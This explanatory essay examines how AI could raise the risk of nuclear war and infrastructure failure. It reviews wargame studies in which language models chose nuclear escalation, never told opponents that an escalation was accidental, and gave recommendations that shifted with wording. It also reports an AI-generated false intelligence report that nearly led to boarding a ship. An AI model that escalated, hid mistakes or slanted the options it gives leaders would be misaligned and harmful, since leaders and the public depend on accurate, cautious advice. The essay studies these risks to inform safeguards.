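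Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had little time and fired, killing both airmen. Having a human make the decision offered little protection because the crew had no good independent way to check the classification. The risk may be smaller at a missile-warning centre, which has more sensors and more senior staff than a Patriot battery, but its staff also have far fewer real events to learn from.

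### Less time to decide

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI gives leaders less time to decide by making new weapons possible. One example is the boost-glide missile, which rises on a rocket, then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. According to the essay, AI-enabled navigation lets such missiles avoid sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, but the essay says these missiles reduce that to less than ten.

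Haste is dangerous in a nuclear crisis. An AI Frontiers essay points out that in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the first days, and officials had time to discard them. But the essay probably blames AI too much for this danger. Satellites can still detect the heat of a boost-glide missile's launch, so leaders mainly lose early radar confirmation and a clear idea of the target. Missiles from submarines close to a coast have also threatened capitals with very little warning since the Cold War. And in 2019, before the current generation of AI, Russia announced that it had deployed its Avangard glider.

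AI could also give leaders less time to decide by speeding up conventional warfare. If one army finds and strikes targets within minutes, its opponent may have to automate more of its response to keep up. A conventional battle could then destroy radars or missile bases that also serve nuclear forces faster than leaders could discuss what the losses meant. This could happen without new missiles or any AI in nuclear command.

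### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles provide it because they are hard to find. If AI could combine satellite images, drone video and underwater sensor data well enough to locate them, a rival might believe it could destroy them all in a first strike. The threatened state would then have a reason to fire before it lost its weapons, or to let junior commanders fire on their own authority.

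Whether a country believes its nuclear forces could survive an attack matters more here than whether they actually could. The World Economic Forum (2018) described how a surveillance system that appeared to see everything might convince an adversary that it could lose its ability to retaliate. Maas and colleagues add that cheap naval drones following nuclear submarines could look like preparations for an attack, even if their owner only wanted to watch. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that precise conventional weapons, guided by AI-processed intelligence, could threaten mobile nuclear forces without the attacker using nuclear weapons first. That could make such an attack easier for leaders to order.

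However, an attacker attempting a disarming strike has to find almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has four submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one at the right moment. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds all four with probability 0.9^4, or 66%. In the other 34% of cases, at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. If the chance of locating each submarine is 50%, the chance of finding all four is only 6%.

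The independence assumption overstates the defender's safety, since a breakthrough that exposed one submarine might expose the whole fleet. But defenders can respond with decoys, quieter boats and AI of their own. Maas and colleagues also report doubts that developers can collect enough reliable images of mobile launchers to train a targeting system. For now, the stronger concern is that a government will overestimate its rival's AI, which it cannot inspect.

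### Cyberattacks and false reports

In a 2025 talk, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin listed several dangers from an adversary's AI, including interference with command systems and disinformation aimed at decision-makers.

The first of these could cause a war even if the intruder only wanted to spy. For example, an intruder might use an AI system to find a flaw in a communications network that carries both conventional and nuclear orders, then exploit it to read conventional traffic. If the country that owns the network discovers the intrusion, it can't tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing to block a retaliatory order. In a crisis, it may prefer to act while its communications still work. A third country could also stage the intrusion so that one nuclear power blames another.

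Maas and colleagues reported in 2023 that there was no evidence of states systematically using AI-enabled cyberweapons, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Since then, AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and fix them. But nuclear forces often use old equipment, and its operators may need months to test a fix that an office computer would receive overnight.

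False reports can reach the military without anyone breaking into its systems. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A Special Operations Command analyst had used a language model to generate the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Armed Americans were planning to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air before anyone found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

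The account comes from anonymous sources, one of whom told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding would still have been several steps short of a nuclear exchange, and the two governments could have stopped at any of them. The check did catch the error, though late. Even so, the case is the clearest evidence so far for the early part of the threat model, because the AI system's error reached forces preparing to confront a nuclear-armed state even though a human analyst was in charge of it.

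Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI systems are enough to cause a catastrophe, even without launching anything, recommending a strike or making a mistake. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI system correctly detects that a rival's mobile missile launchers are moving. The rival might simply be dispersing them for protection, but a worried official reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The report lacks the context that would make it less alarming, and similar reports follow faster than anyone can weigh them.

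Slovic and Lin also doubt that accurate information makes leaders cautious. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran. A nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner, with no more American troops killed. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and in another, 27.6% supported one that would kill 2 million. Slovic calls this insensitivity to large numbers "psychic numbing".

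The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

These experiments suggest that the choice and order of options can change a decision even when every fact is correct. Planning software that drew up a president's options would have this influence, whether or not its designers intended it. But the participants were ordinary citizens, who don't choose nuclear targets, and none of them used AI, so the results don't show that AI makes leaders less cautious.

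### Threats that carry themselves out

AI might also appeal to a government because it removes human caution. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that intervenes. Normally NATO could reasonably doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. The threat would be easier to believe if a computer would launch the weapons automatically once NATO intervened, because Russia's leaders could no longer back down at the last moment.

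Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with British members of parliament and the general public, who found the automated threat more credible than an ordinary one and were more willing to back down. But the choice was hypothetical, and real governments would have intelligence about whether the system existed and whether its owner could switch it off. A false claim to have such a system might also work if the other side believed it.

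A real system would also have to recognize the event that triggers it. It could mistake a NATO exercise near the border for an intervention. Letting officers correct the mistake would weaken the threat, so the danger of accident is part of what makes the threat effective. If the target backs down, the threat prevents one war, but that success could encourage another invasion.

The Soviet Union built something close to this for defence. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, would look for signs of a nuclear attack and test whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it would pass launch authority to a junior officer. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American equivalent.

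### Whether nuclear-armed states will adopt AI

An essay in AI Frontiers makes the best case against the fourth premise, at least for launch decisions. It argues that leaders are very unlikely to hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian rulers would be especially reluctant to share power. An enemy could also manipulate the AI's inputs. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Maas and colleagues likewise found few states seriously interested in automating launch.

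These points are persuasive about a machine that overrules a living leader, but less so about Perimeter, which would have acted only after the leaders were dead or out of contact and so would not have taken control from them. The Chinese requests are also limited evidence, since a military would be unlikely to publish its most sensitive nuclear projects.

The amplification argument requires only that AI be used in warning, intelligence, planning or the systems around them, which is much easier to foresee than automated launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help nuclear commanders make decisions but must never make them on the commanders' behalf. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post. American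 officials told CNN that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards.

Competition also pressures states to adopt AI quickly. AI Frontiers observes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, yet leaders seem to regard any lag in AI as fatal. If they believe that, they will be reluctant to delay a system for another year of testing. Maas and colleagues borrow the phrase "technology roulette" to describe states adopting unsafe technology early because they fear coming second. Old equipment, procurement rules and cautious officers slow adoption, but a fault can do harm as soon as one command centre uses the system.

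### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

AI could also help in the same command centres, which counts against the fifth premise. It could check a reported launch against every other sensor in seconds and flag that the radars show no missiles. In 1979, it might have spotted that the supposed attack matched a training file. If analysts normally take six minutes of a twenty-minute warning to assess the data, and AI cuts that to one, leaders have five more minutes to think. AI could also translate messages during a crisis or search for signs that an alarming video is a forgery.

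Outside a crisis, AI could help governments verify arms-control agreements by counting launchers and spotting new construction in satellite images. This would be useful now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. The same monitoring could also reassure a government that its rival isn't preparing to attack.

Whether these abilities help depends on how people use them. Five extra minutes reduce the danger only if leaders use them to check the alarm, rather than wait for the machine's next update or shorten their procedures because the machine is fast. Counting a rival's launchers makes an agreement easier to trust, but locating them also makes a first strike easier to plan. An AI system that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm seems safer than one that announces attacks, since its errors would more often lead to delay. Delay is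 also risky, because a state that feared missing a real attack might give more people authority to retaliate.

The five premises show that some uses of AI could raise the yearly chance of nuclear war, but not that AI has already raised it, because nobody has measured whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The uses are easier to judge one at a time. A tool that adds independent evidence and leaves time to check it probably lowers the risk, while one that merges all the evidence into a single verdict, or exposes a rival's retaliatory forces, probably raises it.

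### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly answered these dangers with promises that humans will stay in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the American defence authorization act for 2025, cited by AI Frontiers, also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

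The statement by Biden and Xi mattered diplomatically because the two governments had agreed on little else about military AI. Chatham House has proposed extending it to all nuclear-armed states, or having leaders make the promise individually if a joint statement is too difficult. AI Frontiers argues, however, that the promise was easy to make because neither president would have considered doing what it ruled out.

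In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for human control and oversight of such systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A working channel might help more in an emergency than another declaration, because each side could ask the other whether an alarming event was a malfunction.

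These promises give officers little practical direction. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as reported by Futurism, that as far as the federation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command. A senior official replied only that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons. *AI and Nuclear Command*, published by the Arms Control Association in November 2026, argues that security agreements must turn this broad political principle into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network (2026) is developing a framework for states to assess their own systems, including the combined effect of several new technologies.

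A promise that humans will make the launch decision is too weak to prevent cases like that of the missile-warning officer who passes on a mistaken AI summary. Humans make every decision in that case, so every government involved keeps its promise. An operational rule could require that officers see the raw sensor data, that no two sensors depend on the same AI system, and that a commander hear the case against an alarm before acting on it. Commanders could also plant false summaries in exercises and count how many their officers catch. A government could use these tests to learn whether its own safeguards work, but a rival would have to take the results on trust, since no nuclear-armed state is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its warning software.

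## What language models did in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also directly tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in wargames. In these exercises, the models make decisions for imaginary countries on opposing sides of an invented conflict. If the models tend to escalate, leaders who take advice from them might become less cautious.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which eight AI-run countries went through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to attack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, often unpredictably. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that two simple user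 interventions greatly reduced escalation in the same game.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed.

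### How Payne's game worked

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader willing to take risks. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

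On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent in writing, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. The program gave each action a number but showed the models only the descriptions. Returning all forces to their original positions was 0, all-out conventional war was 100, and announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration was 125. A tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target) was 450, threatening the enemy's cities was 850, and destroying them was 1,000. After each turn, the side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game.

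Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action numbered 125 or more, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached each level. Each model has 14 results, because a game against itself counts twice.

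| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the study's 21 games (95%), and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21 (also 95%). Strategic threats appeared in 76% of games. In press coverage, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, whereas Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* applies it to actual use.

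Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use at about 75% and strategic nuclear threats at about half. These lower figures may come from counting players rather than games, since 32 of the 42 players crossed the tactical threshold and 18 made strategic threats or went further.

The 95% figure for tactical use (20 of 21 games) covers every action numbered 450 or more, including two kinds of strategic threat in which no weapon goes off. Payne reports three cases of a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Even if those threats account for three of the 20 games, nuclear weapons went off in at least 17 of the 21, or 81%. Some of those strikes may have been accidents, because the table also counts accidental escalation.

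There were three all-out strategic attacks. Gemini chose one, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated 25% of the time. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), an essay for a general audience, and Axios both give that figure for tactical nuclear use, but in the paper it also covers mere signalling. For actions at 450 or above, the paper's main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14% (4 of 28 cases), a difference that a single case would explain.

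No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action taken was returning forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An AI adviser that behaved this way would be a poor guide in a real-world false alarm, when a leader may need to admit a mistake quickly and consider whether the other side has made one.

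### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold in only one. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in all eight games and won six. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models, but only two of six with a deadline.

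The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be luck. The model crossed the threshold in nine of those twelve games, including all eight with deadlines. If the nine had fallen at random, they would have included all eight deadline games only about 2% of the time (4 in 220).

However, the games with deadlines also used different stories from those without, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. In one deadline game, the models were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were warned that the government could be overthrown and told that "all options must be considered". A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

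A deadline also removed the consequences of a late attack. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. The game then ended, so the other side could not retaliate. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon just before a deadline would still face the enemy's missiles.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring rules favour escalation. A side that makes a concession loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much, and the rules deduct nothing for dead civilians. They also give each side a reason to use tactical nuclear weapons, because a threat against cities counts in full only after one side has used them. Before then, it gains no more territory than an ordinary nuclear threat.

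The game is also zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. In a real crisis, both sides can benefit from a compromise. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended with the Soviet Union removing its missiles from Cuba while the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. This left both countries much better off than a nuclear war would have. Payne's game could not reward such a bargain, so it is less surprising that no model offered one.

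The rules don't fully explain how far the models escalated, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself under the same scoring system, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond signalling. When Claude played itself in a different scenario, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some evidence that AI players' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let each side set its own agenda. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

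League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training material instead. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. A model trained on these texts could learn a more aggressive strategy than leaders follow in private.

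The remedy depends on the explanation. If the goal causes the escalation, officers could reduce it by asking a model for ways to end a crisis instead of ways to win it. If the training material causes it, careful instructions may not be enough. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to win might bring out what the model learned about winning in training.

### Different answers from the same model

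Two later studies also tested GPT-5.2, with strikingly different results.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 12–20 turns | Crossed it in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a single answer | Under 2% of answers |
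| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear-armed side on the final turn | 100% of answers in English |

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), the enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The model was told that its leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. The prompt didn't mention civilians.

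Part of the contrast between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

A model that almost never chooses nuclear weapons in a single answer could therefore still use them in nearly half of its long games. Payne's figure of 95% is higher, and the choices in his games weren't independent, since one strike often provoked another. But the calculation shows why a rate per game can be much higher than a rate per decision.

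Small changes to a question can also change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Across the eight models, the share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use was 31% when the country seeking advice was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. That gap may reflect the two countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias.

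Language strongly affected launch recommendations in Touchent's study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese runs when its side was already winning. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied only the language the model was told to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English, which was unrelated to war, had raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

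The few results from newer models suggest that one model's behaviour doesn't reliably predict another's. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese, but in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

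This instability weakens any general claim, alarming or reassuring, about how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis. It is also a practical problem if a model is used as an adviser, because two officers could ask it about the same crisis and get different recommendations without knowing it unless they compared answers.

### How much the games say about real crises

Twenty-one games is a small sample. If they were a random sample of some larger set of games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of tactical nuclear use would run from 76% to nearly 100%, so use would be common even at the lower end. The larger problem is that nobody knows how Payne's seven scenarios compare with the crises governments are likely to face, and running more games with the same scenarios would not solve this.

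Payne's study also had no human players for comparison. Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons with the restraint that leaders have shown since 1945, but those leaders were in real crises and knew that people would die. Humans playing for territory in a fictional war might use nuclear weapons often too. Without a human comparison group, the study can show that the models escalate under these rules, but not that they are more dangerous than people.

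Lamparth and colleagues had the right kind of comparison group, but their game left out nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human MBA participants under more closely matched conditions, giving both the same briefings and options in four geopolitical simulations. However, business students may not handle a nuclear crisis the way generals would.

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models produce evidence about models, not about how humans behave in a crisis. This is a good objection to using the games to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one to using them to find faults in a model that might advise a president. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, similarly supports wargames as stress tests for AI advisers, but argues that their results should not inform military planning or policy without a safety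 case that outsiders can audit.

Some analysts already use language models to inform policy. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative Washington think tank, used GPT-5.1 to compare American nuclear postures, running each scenario 100 times. A flaw in such simulations could affect which weapons a country buys or where it puts them, years before any crisis.

### From playing the leader to advising one

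No government is proposing to let models command countries, as they did in Payne's study. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, but models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". Axios reported that the American military used Claude during the January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, though that doesn't mean Claude recommended the raid.

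A language model could tilt a president's choice towards escalation even if the president kept every promise of human control, because presidents usually choose from a few options that their staff have prepared. A model that helped prepare those options could leave out a concession or describe a tactical strike as controlled. It could also list an attack beside a much larger one, which made the attack look moderate in survey experiments by Slovic and colleagues.

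But advice also passes through people who can reject it. Suppose a model recommends nuclear use in 2% of severe crises, and its recommendation raises the leader's chance of ordering a strike by five percentage points. The added chance per crisis is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If the model recommended a strike every time, as GPT-5.2 did in Touchent's English tests, the added chance would be 5%. The wargames provide estimates of the first number, which vary enormously, and none of the second. Automation bias could make the second number large, while distrust of machines could make it close to zero or even negative.

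An experiment could measure how AI advice affects leaders' decisions in a nuclear crisis. Researchers would recruit former officials and senior officers to play national leaders, and randomly assign them a human adviser, an AI adviser or no adviser. Everyone would face the same crisis with the same information. The main outcome would be how often the leaders chose a nuclear threat or strike, and researchers could also record how long they took and whether they asked for more evidence. Another group could receive an AI adviser designed to be aggressive, to see how many leaders resisted its advice.

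Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If 10% of leaders with human advisers used nuclear weapons, and AI advice doubled that to 20%, researchers would need about 200 leaders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few countries have that many former officials with experience of nuclear decisions. Researchers could also recruit junior officers, or have each participant play several crises, though people who have been through one simulated nuclear war may be more careful in the next.

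## How far infrastructure failures have spread without AI

Besides nuclear war, the existing danger people most often expect AI to amplify is the failure of power, payment and computing systems. These systems have failed on a large scale many times without AI, and those failures show how far a fault can spread, what has stopped it and how many people have died.

### Tight coupling and the flash crash of 2010

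In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on each other so immediately that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of accidents around this idea after studying the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling: operators can't delay or reorder steps, only one method will work, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A power grid is tightly coupled because supply has to match demand from second to second, while a university is loosely coupled because it can replace an absent teacher or postpone a class.

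The other half of the theory is complexity, meaning that parts interact in ways their designers did not foresee. At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sometimes have serious accidents no matter how careful its staff are.

American markets fell very quickly on May 6, 2010, in what traders call the flash crash. A joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that, on an afternoon when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another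 within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a penny. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was almost 1,000 points, or 9%, below the previous day's close.

At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers ended the fall by automatically pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by 3 p.m. most shares had returned to roughly their earlier prices. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Shares had lost nearly $1 trillion in market value but regained most of it, so the lasting losses were small and fell on people who had sold at the bottom. Regulators then introduced similar pauses for individual shares, which loosened the coupling.

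### Dependence between infrastructures

A fault can also cross from one kind of system to another. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly set out a framework for studying this in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001). Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, summarize its four kinds of dependence:

- Physical: one system needs another's goods, as a water pump needs electricity.
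- Cyber: one system needs another's data or control signals.
- Geographic: two systems share a place, so one flood can wreck both.
- Logical: any other link, usually through people's decisions about money or staff.

One of the framework's examples is the Galaxy 4 communications satellite, which failed in May 1998. Most American pagers stopped receiving messages, and hospitals that used them lost their usual way of calling doctors, even though nothing inside the hospitals had broken. *Controlling Cascading Failure* calls such effects indirect because the second system delivers less without itself malfunctioning. These effects are hard to foresee because a hospital can inspect its own equipment without learning which satellite carries its messages.

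### Cascading failure and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

In a cascading failure, each broken part overloads or disables others. Power lines are prone to this because when one fails, the electricity it was carrying immediately shifts to the remaining lines.

The largest blackout in North American history began in Ohio on August 14, 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines. Its control-room alarm software failed shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators didn't notice. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down, each shutdown adding load to the lines still running. Cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron could still have contained the problem, but the operators were unaware of it. Just before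 4:06 p.m. another major line shut down, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across much of the Northeast and Ontario.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the 2003 blackout affected an area with 50 million people. Most got their power back within two days, though some waited up to four. Estimates of American losses ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The cascade stopped partly because automatic switches split the grid into islands. Some of these, including much of western New York, generated enough power to meet their own demand and kept running. Stronger networks farther away absorbed the surges.

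The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 had a different mechanism. Voltage rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. The trade site Digital Substation reports that both countries lost their entire national load in about 90 seconds. *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (ECO News, 2026) reports that it was the first blackout of its kind to result from excess voltage. A 49-member expert panel, in findings published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that cut their output too quickly. This is close to Perrow's picture of an accident, in which separate weaknesses combine in a way nobody planned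 for.

The lines to France disconnected automatically, which kept the collapse out of nearly all the rest of Europe. Engineers then restarted power stations that can run without outside electricity and built small working grids around them. Power Peak Digest notes that some first attempts failed, but electricity from France and Morocco helped. Power was fully back after about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The Spanish employers' federation put the cost at about €1.6 billion.

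### Common-cause failure: CrowdStrike and NotPetya

In a common-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. The systems don't need to be connected to one another, so cutting the links between them doesn't prevent the failure.

The clearest example came on July 19, 2024, when CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The company's own inquiry found that the file made the software try to read a 21st input value when only 20 existed, which crashed Windows. Because Falcon loads as a computer starts, many machines crashed again at every restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were down, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a firm that insures against computer outages, estimated direct losses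 of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Repairing the rest took longer because someone often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Nearly all were working again within ten days. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, so organizations with a mixture of systems could keep some of them running.

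The NotPetya attack of June 27, 2017 combined a common cause with a cascade. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with hiding the program in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. From each infected computer, it copied itself to others on the same network, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already issued a fix. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their data. It spread worldwide through the internal networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

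NotPetya spread mainly within private networks rather than across the open internet, so it ran out of targets as companies took their machines offline. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. It could recover that quickly only because one copy of the data that controlled access to its network had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack reached it.

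### Why the length of an outage matters for deaths

Short blackouts kill few people, and official counts usually miss most of the deaths. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths beyond what they would expect for that place and season.

| Outage | Population of the area | Length | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 58 million | up to 16 hours | 167 | 3 |
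| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | about a day | 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 29 million | up to four days | 246 counted, about 700 excess | 8 or 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | days to 11 months | 2,975 | 900 |

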